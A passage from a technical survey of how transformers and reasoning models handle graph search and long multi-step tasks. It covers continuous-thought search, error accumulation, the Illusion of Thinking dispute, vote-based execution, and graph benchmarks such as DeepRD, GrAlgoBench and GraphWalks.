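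This horizon differs from the lookahead used to measure how hard a problem is. If the goal in the family tree is ten generations beyond Eve, the lookahead is still 3, but the goal is 13 edges from Bob, too far for a six-layer model of this kind to detect. The model doesn't check for dead ends, so it would have to choose between Carol and George by their order in a fixed list.

The check also gives only a yes or no, so if two children are both within range, the model may choose the one with the longer path. Ma and Sojoudi therefore don't claim that extra layers make the whole search exponentially shorter.

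### Continuous thoughts

A written search names one node at a time. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced an alternative called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After each pass, Coconut feeds the vector from the last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. This vector can in principle represent several nodes at once.

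Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that this allows a two-layer transformer to carry out a breadth-first search. In their construction, the continuous thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ_{v ∈ V_c} u_v,

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, |V_c| is the size of that set and u_v is the vector for node v. Starting from node 5 in the six-node graph, the thoughts are:

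| Step | Nodes in the thought | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 4 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 4, 1, 6 | 0.45 |

The first layer stores both ends of every edge together. In the second layer, the current thought attends to all edges that start at one of its nodes and adds the nodes they lead to. A further computation removes small contributions from other nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. To decide whether node 6 or node 2 is reachable, the model compares the last thought with the vectors for both nodes. Node 6 scores 0.45 and node 2 scores 0.

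The search needs at most D continuous thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the best earlier result for written tokens, which needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes. Ma and Sojoudi's depth-first search reduces that to at most 2(n − 1) steps. In both their search and the continuous construction, the vectors grow with the number of nodes. On a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10, the continuous search needs at most 10 thoughts, while the written search needs up to 1,998 tokens. On a single chain of 1,000 nodes, both methods need up to 999 steps. Zhu and colleagues left open whether a written search could use fewer steps.

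They also trained small models on questions that take three or four hops and offer two possible answers. A two-layer Coconut model was almost always right. Models that wrote out their steps scored about 75 percent with two layers and 83 percent with 12. However, the written solutions in their training data contained only the correct path, so these models had to choose the right branch immediately. The experiment doesn't compare Coconut with a written search that can backtrack.

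The trained model's continuous thoughts resembled those in the proof, but they gave more weight to the correct path. At the fourth step, the average attention score was 2.23 for edges on that path, 0.61 for all edges leaving the frontier (the nodes the search had just reached), and 0.12 for edges from unreachable nodes. It is surprising that the model kept the other branches at all, because its training never presented them as steps in a solution. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses mathematically how training on single paths can produce this behaviour.

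Later studies cast doubt on whether larger Coconut models search in this way. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) fine-tuned pretrained language models with the method and found that the models didn't need the continuous thoughts to perform well. The target entity dominated the thoughts from the start, even though the task was meant to require exploring several paths. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that Coconut's reasoning pattern can collapse. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) re-examined the apparent breadth-first pattern on graph tasks and argues that such patterns aren't enough to establish how a model reaches its answer. Parallel search in a single vector has been proven possible, and there is some evidence for it in tiny models trained from scratch, but it hasn't been shown in pretrained ones.

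### One long chain or many short ones

A model can use the same number of written tokens for one long chain of thought or for many short ones whose answers it combines by voting. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compare these approaches on undirected graphs with two separate parts, where the model must decide which of two nodes is connected to a starting node.

They prove that one chain of polynomial length can always solve this problem. If L is not contained in TC0, a majority vote over polynomially many fixed-length chains does no better than guessing on large graphs. Voting doesn't help because a threshold gate can count the votes, so a fixed-depth transformer, its fixed-length chains and the vote together still form a circuit in TC0.

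For chains of moderate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each written step reveals the neighbours of one node. When the graph is two separate paths of 20 edges, a chain of 19 steps always finds the answer. A chain of nine steps or fewer is right exactly half the time, so taking a vote among many such chains doesn't improve accuracy.

That graph might seem unfair to short chains, since they can't reach the other end. A second type of graph allows them to. It has a series of d junctions, and from each one a short route of l edges and a long route of 2l edges lead to the next. The shortest path has l · d edges, but a model that can't tell the routes apart will take the long one about half the time and need around 1.5 · l · d steps. For 100 junctions and short routes of five edges, the theorem gives these bounds:

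| Steps allowed | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 525 | At most 50.1% |
| 1,300 | At least 98.9% |

The shortest path has only 500 edges, so a model that guessed right at all 100 junctions could finish in 525 steps, but that is extremely unlikely. If the chains are independent, a majority vote would need tens of thousands of them for the vote to be right two times out of three. The number of chains needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

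The simplified model assumes that a transformer can't recognize a goal more than one edge away. This is a strong assumption, since a transformer with several layers might be able to. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, a ten-layer model could recognize a goal 129 edges away. A given graph would then require a shorter chain, but a long enough graph would still exceed any fixed horizon. Experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues also support the general conclusion. They found the same advantage for long chains in small transformers they trained and in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. When they trained a model on the connectivity task with reinforcement learning, its chains gradually became longer.

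### What training finds

The constructions above prove that suitable weights exist, but as Sanford and colleagues note, training may not find them. In their experiments on connectivity, a transformer with 60 million parameters scored 92.9 percent after training on 1,000 examples, slightly below the best graph neural network at 94.0 percent. With 100,000 examples, the transformer reached 98.0 percent and the best graph neural network 94.4 percent. The transformer could represent the solution in both cases, but it needed more data to learn it.

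Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether trained models need as much depth as the theory predicts. They used a task in which the model tracks the combined effect of a sequence of shuffles of five objects. This amounts to following a known path through a state graph with 60 nodes, so it tests following and not searching. For each model size, they recorded the longest sequence length n at which the best training run was still at least 95 percent accurate. The results fit two formulas:

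layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8, for models of width 512, and

n = 7.2 · log₂(width) − 41.7, for models with six layers.

A model needs about five more layers to handle a sequence twice as long, while doubling its width adds only about seven shuffles. By these formulas, a 24-layer model can handle about 310 shuffles, but a six-layer model of width 1,024 can handle only about 30. The researchers' proofs use four or eight extra layers per doubling of the length, depending on whether the layers share weights, so training found solutions about as efficient as those in the proofs. The researchers kept only the best runs, so the formulas describe what training can achieve, and a typical run may do worse.

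For written depth-first search, Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find the two heads in the second layer. All their training examples are copies of one small graph with the nodes relabelled, together with a search record that visits several dead ends and returns from each. Even so, the trained model learns the right rule for every directed graph with the same number of nodes. After a training time t, its worst total error over any search is at most proportional to

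t^(−(N−1)/N),

where N is the number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 situations taken from 300 random graphs. The states that took longest to learn were those in which the current node also had an edge back to the node the search had come from.

A single graph shape is enough here, unlike with the star graphs where next-token training failed. Any unvisited child is a valid move in a depth-first search, so the model never has to look ahead.

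The proof also simplifies the training by fixing the first layer and starting the second from carefully chosen weights, of which only those that direct attention are updated. The proof doesn't cover deeper models with a longer horizon. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) also proves that learning is possible, but only with the right data. For choosing the correct branch on large graphs, the evidence still comes from experiments like those of Saparov and colleagues, in which models stopped learning a search algorithm well before their depth became the limit.

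## Long calculations and puzzles as chains of dependent steps

The proofs about written steps assume that a model carries out each step correctly. Real models make mistakes, and in a long calculation one mistake can spoil every result that depends on it. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues used computation graphs to study when this happens. A computation graph offers no choice of route, so testing a model on one mostly measures how well it follows a known procedure.

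### Three tasks as computation graphs

One task is to multiply two numbers of up to five digits each. Another is a logic puzzle called Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each of several houses, what car each person drives and so on. The nodes of its graph are partly completed tables. The third task is an exercise in dynamic programming, a technique that builds the answer to a problem from the answers to smaller ones. Given a list of integers, the solver has to choose numbers with the largest possible sum without choosing two neighbours. If aᵢ is the number at position i, the best sum available from that position onwards is

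Dᵢ = max(Dᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + Dᵢ₊₂, 0),

where any D beyond the end of the list is 0. The solver works from right to left:

```
Position    1  2  3  4  5
Number      3  2  1  5  2
Best sum    8  7  5  5  2
```

The best choice is 3 and 5, which add up to 8.

Dziri and colleagues measure reasoning depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent results, and average parallelism, which is the number of nodes divided by the depth. The graph for 7 × 49 has nine nodes and a depth of four, so its average parallelism is 2.25. They also define a width, meant to reflect how many results the solver must keep track of at once. Accuracy on all three tasks fell from almost perfect to almost zero as the problems grew. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59 percent of the time.

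After fine-tuning on 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples had every step written out. The researchers also trained for much longer to see whether grokking would occur, spending about $50,000 on 60 passes through the multiplication problems, but accuracy on larger problems didn't improve.

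### Fragments seen in training

To find out how the models got some answers right, Dziri and colleagues took each node in a model's written calculation, together with everything it depended on, and counted how often that fragment occurred in the training data. Fragments from correctly solved problems were significantly more common there than those from incorrectly solved ones. They conclude that the models largely matched fragments they had seen and did not learn the general procedure. But this evidence is a correlation. Common fragments may also be easier to compute, so a model that had learned the procedure imperfectly might show the same pattern.

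Models can also get parts of an answer right without doing the whole calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. To find such shortcuts, the researchers used a measure called relative information gain,

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known. The measure is 1 for the last digit of the product if X is both last digits. It is 0.79 for the first digit of the product if X is both first digits, but only about 0.09 for the second digit. The models did predict first and last digits correctly much more often than whole products.

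The researchers also sorted the errors in the written steps into three types. Suppose a model working out 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 73. This is a local error, because the inputs are right but the calculation is wrong. If the model then carries the 7 and writes 28 + 7 = 35, the 35 is a propagation error, because the addition is right but the carried 7 is wrong. If the model still ends with 343, the final answer is a restoration error, a correct value that doesn't follow from the steps before it.

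Almost all nodes near the inputs were correct, but the share of correct nodes fell towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors, so the models could generally do single steps but not long series of them. Restoration errors suggest that the models had memorized answers. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size not covered by its training on written steps, 82.3 percent of its correct answers had at least one error in their steps.

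### Multiplication scores since 2023

Multiplication is now much less of a problem for models that write out their reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 97.8 percent with maximal reasoning and 14.2 percent with minimal reasoning, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. In November 2026, *Sketchpad* compared models on 220 addition and multiplication problems, using numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits for addition and 2 to 20 digits for multiplication. The best of ten existing models answered 217 correctly. The Sketchpad system, which uses a model with 0.8 billion parameters that processes three cells of the written calculation at a time, answered all 220 correctly.

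The new scores show that writing out the steps can overcome the limits of predicting one word after another, at least for numbers of this length. Dziri and colleagues had suggested that it couldn't. Models have improved much less at multiplying without written steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026), most models multiply three-digit numbers correctly this way more than 90 percent of the time, but five-digit numbers were still too hard for the best models.

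### How small error rates add up

The criticism that small errors build up as a model writes applies to steps as well as tokens. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. The accuracy it needs for even odds of finishing is therefore

p = (½)^(1/n).

A Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, so p, the chance of getting each move right, must be about 99.93 percent for a model to have an even chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake. A model that makes one mistake in every hundred moves has almost no chance of doing that.

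| Accuracy per step (%) | Steps with even odds of success | Chance of 1,023 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 69 | 0.003% |
| 99.9 | 693 | 36% |
| 99.99 | 6,931 | 90% |

The formula can also be a reason for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a tiny gain on a single-step test but lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

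The argument rests on two assumptions. Errors must be independent and equally likely at every step, and the model must never recover from one. Dziri and colleagues also analyse a version that allows some recovery. Let ε be the probability of an error at a step that starts from a correct result, and let c be the greatest probability of returning to the correct result after an error. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

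sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c,

and for long chains this upper bound approaches c / (c + ε). They take c to be very small, because a wrong intermediate number seldom leads to the right answer by chance. A model that checks its work could have a much larger c. If ε is 0.1 percent and c is 10 percent, the bound is 99 percent, and the argument no longer predicts failure.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

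*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, set off a dispute about what such failures mean. The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, and another was Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides without moving backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present.

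The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. All of them solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had not reached their token limit. Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it began to fail with eight discs, which take 255. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

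A constant error rate per move doesn't fit these results. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. If half the attempts had gone wrong by move 50, accuracy would be 98.6 percent per move, and the model would solve the five-disc puzzle only 65 percent of the time. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, but it got past move 100 with 10. So the error rate must have depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves.

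*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blames the models' failures on the design of the tests. One objection is that long solutions exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for N discs takes roughly 10 · (2ᴺ − 1) tokens, so a limit of 64,000 leaves room for only 12 discs. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before they reached nine discs. He therefore argues that the models chose to stop early, and cites one that wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long.

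In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end, for example around move 100 of 1,023. Cutting the answer short would not explain a wrong move at that point. They also removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that the puzzle has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the boat's capacity. With a boat for three, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, yet the original study had counted these as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them too. Their main finding about this puzzle still holds, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

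Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. The two results are compatible, because a model may be able to write the procedure and still lose track of the steps when it has to carry out hundreds of them.

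Random token sampling doesn't explain the failures either. When DeepSeek-R1 always used its most probable token, it failed at eight discs. With normal sampling, it solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disc puzzles and failed at nine. Even without sampling, errors can still occur unpredictably from one step to the next. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), language models had to list the first moves of a ten-disc solution with the disc labels shuffled, so that they couldn't repeat a memorized answer. Accuracy collapsed as in the Apple study, and the decline fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. Accuracy on the dynamic programming task from 2023 followed the same pattern, even with detailed instructions in the prompt. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, and still describes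 a sharp collapse on long Tower of Hanoi problems.

### Execution when the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues argue that the Apple researchers mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. Their own task requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

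Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best model in the first group tested, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors when it answered without written reasoning. The same models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The main difficulty was keeping the total up to date while also looking up the next number.

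Errors also became more likely as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of independence. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models handled a long, correct history well, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that the models continue the pattern of a conversation full of mistakes. For these models, pⁿ overestimates the chance of getting all n steps right if p is the accuracy of the first step.

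Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect, even when all the earlier answers were wrong, possibly because the software removes their earlier chains of thought from the prompt. For models without reasoning, showing only the most recent turns also helped.

The researchers then asked how many words a reasoning model could process in one reply and still be right at least 80 percent of the time. The last column gives the accuracy per step that pⁿ would imply.

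| Model (2025) | Steps | Implied accuracy per step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99 |

Without written steps, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. A sum isn't strictly serial, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues also tested models on multiplying 2 × 2 matrices in sequence. Without written steps, no model could multiply even two, but reasoning again made much longer sequences possible.

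### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty discs takes 1,048,575 moves. A model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of completing it in one attempt. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training that errs far more often than that.

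The MAKER system uses separate model calls for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next step. No call receives the rest of the history, so old mistakes can't influence it.

The software repeats the call for each move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

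1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. The table uses an assumed rate of one error per thousand calls, roughly the rate the researchers found for short replies.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Chance of solving 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically 0 |
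| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves. Giving each call more moves would require far more computation, because two long answers seldom agree exactly. Voting also works here because it corrects each move before the next one depends on it. Mirtaheri and colleagues had found that voting on the final answers of many short chains helps little when no single chain is long enough.

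Voting fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. The software therefore discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or don't follow the required format, because both are signs of faulty reasoning. With a looser check, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Even with the stricter check, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

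The researchers gave the system a strategy for solving the puzzle and decided what counted as a step. A standard strategy for an even number of discs alternates between moving the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed order and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc, so no search is needed. Meyerson and colleagues describe promising early results with a version that breaks up large multiplications on its own, but they leave open which problems can be broken up this way.

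### Long paths and difficult choices

The failures on the Tower of Hanoi come mainly from the length of the path. Shojaee and colleagues accepted any legal solution, not just the shortest. Since a player can always undo a move in this puzzle, no legal move makes it unsolvable. The wrong moves they recorded were therefore illegal ones, such as taking a disc from under another, which suggests that the model had lost track of the discs. MAKER's results fit this explanation. When each call started from the correct position, its small model made only about one error per thousand calls, and voting corrected those. Long multiplication also has a fixed procedure, so failures there are also errors in execution, unless the model never learned the procedure.

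Claude could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong around move 4 of the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, so length can't explain the failure. At each step of River Crossing, the solver has several options for who crosses or who brings the boat back. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles of this size are also rare in training data. In one of their examples with just two pairs, Claude also misread the rule and rejected a safe arrangement.

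Checkers Jumping combines both problems. Its pieces can't move backwards, so a poor choice can leave the player with no legal move. The prompt for this puzzle gave the model a search algorithm that tries possible moves and backtracks. The lack of improvement is weak evidence about execution because the model still had to search. Einstein's puzzle also involves more choice than its computation graph shows. The graph records the order in which a program applied the clues, but a model has to work out which clues to combine next.

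Researchers can separate the two kinds of error more directly by recording both the move and its result. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping and has the model write the new position after every move, so that researchers can tell a wrong move from a correct move with a wrong result. Benchmarks that control lookahead test the difficulty of choosing a move more cleanly than these puzzles do, because larger puzzles usually also have longer solutions.

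## Testing reasoning models on graphs of controlled size

A program that generates graphs can vary the length of a path separately from the difficulty of choosing it, which most puzzles don't allow. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) give other reasons for testing models on graphs in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*. A graph takes many tokens to list, and the answer doesn't appear in the list, so the model has to derive it. The answer is a number or a set of nodes, which a program can check exactly, whereas a grader of mathematics problems has to recognize that 10% and 0.1 are the same answer. Changing a few edges creates a new problem, so a memorized answer helps little. The program can also make sure that every problem has a solution, which the Apple study didn't do for its River Crossing puzzles.

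The number of nodes alone is a poor measure of difficulty, however. NLGraph, a benchmark from 2023, uses random graphs in which each pair of nodes shares an edge with probability p. In a graph of N nodes, the average distance between two nodes is about

(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + ½.

The hard problems in NLGraph have at least 26 nodes and an edge probability p of at least 0.3, so the average distance between nodes is at most 1.8. With 100 nodes and the same p, the average falls to 1.7, so the goal is slightly closer in a bigger graph. Rameshkumar and colleagues found in October 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote a correct path for 96 percent of these problems and o3-mini for 99 percent. These scores are weak evidence of the models' ability to search, because the average lookahead is below 2.

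### Lookaheads of up to 800

To make the problems harder, Rameshkumar and colleagues adapted the generator that Saparov and colleagues had used to train small transformers. Their Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD) contains 2,220 problems, with lookaheads from 2 to 800. In each graph, 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches leave the starting node, and there are ten graphs for each combination of lookahead and number of branches. Each graph comes in two forms. In one, the prompt lists the edges as pairs of numbers, and the model has to write a complete path to the goal. In the other, each edge becomes a sentence with invented words, as in the curriculum experiments by Huang and colleagues, and the model only has to give the next step of a proof.

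When the graphs were given as lists of edges, accuracy fell abruptly towards zero. For DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, it fell at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which aren't reasoning models, failed at smaller lookaheads. The researchers ran the more expensive o3 on only a small part of the data. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it solved 10 percent of the problems with two branches and none of the others.

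When the problems were written as sentences, accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of roughly 16 to 32, even though the model had to produce only one step. When the graph had few branches, accuracy settled near the rate for random guessing rather than zero. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy on large problems, but it usually replied in fewer than ten tokens, and Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect it was guessing.

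Output limits can't explain these failures. For most lookahead values, a path in DeepRD has a few hundred edges, while a large Tower of Hanoi requires thousands of moves. The reasoning models also rarely reached their token limit, and their outputs got shorter as the problems got harder, as in the Apple study.

### Overlooking edges in a long list

DeepRD also includes unbranched chains of up to 1,536 edges. Models did better on these than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still dropped quickly on long chains. When the researchers listed a chain's edges in path order, all the models were nearly perfect. The difficulty must therefore come largely from finding the right edge in a shuffled list hundreds of times in a row.

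Rameshkumar and colleagues also read 40 of DeepSeek-R1's failed chains of thought on graphs with lookaheads of at least 300. In 20 of them, the model concluded that there was no path. In 15 of these, it overlooked a necessary edge partway along the path, and in the other five it overlooked one of the edges at the starting node. In one case, the model considered the edge from 860 to 227 and then rejected it as "not listed". After such a mistake, it continued correctly along the wrong branch until that branch ended. In the other 20, the model gave a wrong path, and 16 of these chains contained an invented edge.

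These errors make it harder to interpret the drop as a failure of search. If all the branches are equally long, a graph with a lookahead of 100 has about 200 edges when there are two branches and 1,600 when there are 16. The list of edges gets longer as the lookahead increases, so either could cause the drop. A cleaner test would keep the number of edges fixed while varying the lookahead, as Saparov and colleagues did with graphs of up to 41 nodes. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained with a curriculum, learned to choose the right branch at a lookahead of 256 without writing anything first, so the drop isn't an inherent limit of transformers.

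### Nine tasks on pieces of real networks

Zhang and colleagues built a broader test, GrAlgoBench, from 2,700 small graphs of 8 to 160 nodes. They took these graphs from real networks, including city streets, flight routes and links between Wikipedia pages. The nine tasks are grouped into three categories by the kind of algorithm models tend to use.

| Group | Tasks, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
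| Enumeration | Find the largest number of edges at any node; find the three linked nodes with the greatest total weight; find the largest set of nodes that are all linked to each other |
| Exploration | Count the root-to-leaf paths in a tree whose total weight exceeds a threshold; count the nodes within k hops of a given node; find the diameter |
| Greedy algorithms | Find the largest subgraph in which every node has at least k edges; find the lowest total weight of edges that connects all nodes; find the node that can reach the fewest others within a given distance |

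Each model answered every problem several times, and only its most frequent answer counts in the table. The scores are percentages for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Nodes | Enumeration | Exploration | Greedy algorithms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31–50 | 59 | 50 | 39 | 49 |
| 51–80 | 43 | 40 | 31 | 38 |
| 81–120 | 51 | 18 | 16 | 28 |
| 121–160 | 28 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

On graphs of more than 120 nodes, every model in the study averaged below 50 percent by this measure, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 36 percent. When one correct answer among several attempts counted as success, Gemini scored 50 percent and two 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 scored somewhat higher.

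Zhang and colleagues call the third group "intuition" and conclude that models struggle with intuitive decisions. Judging from the tasks, a simpler explanation may be that a single mistake in adding up the weights of more than a hundred edges makes the total wrong, whereas a model might guess the size of the largest fully linked set because it is usually a small number.

A larger graph is harder to solve and also makes the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave longer names to the nodes in graphs of 80 nodes and 200 edges, which lengthened the prompt from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens without changing the graphs' structure. On the task of finding the heaviest three linked nodes, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 100 to 22 percent and GPT-OSS-120B's from 68 to 10 percent. Much of the decline on large graphs may therefore come from the length of the text. Length could also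 be one reason why accuracy in DeepRD collapsed earlier when graphs were described in sentences than when they were given as pairs of numbers.

### Errors and self-checking

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label the errors in wrong answers, and three postgraduate students checked a sample of the labels. Qwen3-32B made far more errors in carrying out an algorithm than in choosing one (35.3 against 5.5 percent on the exploration tasks, and 48.6 against 5.7 percent on the greedy tasks). More than 21 percent of the labels in each group were for misremembering the graph. This matches what was found in R1's chains of thought on DeepRD, and the execution errors Sinha and colleagues found in running totals.

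The researchers then asked why the models write so much. One possibility is that a model keeps going after it has found the answer. They measured this as

(1/N) · Σ T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ,

where N is the number of responses that contain the correct answer, Tᵢ is the length of response i and T̂ᵢ is its length up to the point where the correct answer first appears. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the result was above 0.88 on all the graph tasks, so at most about an eighth of a typical successful response came after the answer.

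Most of the excess came earlier, when the model went back over its own steps. Zhang and colleagues split each response at words such as "wait" and "but", and used a language model to identify which pieces were self-checks. In most cases, fewer than 30 percent of the self-checks correctly identified an earlier error. The rest mainly repeated earlier steps or added irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues call this checking ineffective, but their criterion also counts a check of a correct step as ineffective, even if it was worth making, because there was no error to find. A better measure would be the share of existing errors that the checks catch.

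### GraphWalks

OpenAI introduced GraphWalks in 2025 to test how well models reason over very long prompts. The prompt contains a directed graph whose nodes have meaningless hexadecimal labels, and an instruction to perform one of two operations. In the BFS task, the model has to list the nodes at a given depth from a starting node. In the parents task, it has to list the nodes with an edge to a given node. In the six-node graph with the edges 5 → 4 → 1, 5 → 3 → 6 and 2 → 3, a BFS from node 5 to depth 2 should return 1 and 6, and the parents of node 3 are 5 and 2.

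The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed nodes that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct nodes that are listed):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two corrections. The first is to the BFS prompt, which could originally be read to mean all nodes up to the given depth. In the example, a model that read it this way would also list 3 and 4, lowering precision to 50 percent and F1 to 67 percent. Anthropic's version specifies nodes at exactly that depth. The second is to the scoring of problems with no correct nodes, such as finding the parents of node 5. The published formula gives an empty answer 0 even though it is right, while Anthropic gives it full marks.

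These are the F1 scores from June 2026, in percent, for prompts of about 256,000 and one million tokens.

| Model | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Mythos 5 scored just under 100 percent on the shorter parents task because it missed one node of one problem in four of its five runs. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's announcement and may not include the corrections, so the gap between the companies' models could be smaller than it looks.

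Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, appeared in September. Its section on long prompts no longer includes GraphWalks and reports only ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled file and documentation. Anthropic praises ProgramBench for resembling practical work but does not say why it left GraphWalks out.

GraphWalks involves little search of the kind that DeepRD tests. To find a node's parents, a model only has to scan a long list for edges that lead to that node. The BFS task has no goal and no wrong branches, because the model must list or follow every node it reaches from the current set. High scores therefore show that a model can look up edges and keep track of nodes accurately. They suggest that the newest models would overlook fewer edges than DeepSeek-R1 did, but they do not show how well those models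 would choose between branches at a lookahead of 300.

### The effect of reading the graph first

The scores also depend on how the prompt is arranged. If the question comes last, a left-to-right transformer processes the whole graph without knowing which node matters. Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, compare this to a reader who must update a state while going through a sequence once. If the reader knows the starting state, which takes b bits to record, b bits of memory are enough. If the starting state comes at the end, the reader may need to remember the outcome for every possible start, which can take

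b · 2ᵇ bits.

With 1,024 possible states, that is 10,240 bits instead of 10. Zou and Tang use this worst case only as motivation, because a transformer can look back at earlier text.

The researchers had each model attempt a problem five times, then gave it the five chains of thought along with the same graph and asked again. On the parents task at 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro at first listed exactly the right nodes for 29.2 percent of the problems. The share rose to 43.0 percent when the chains of thought came after the graph and to 81.8 percent when they came before it. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 66.4, 83.2 and 100 percent.

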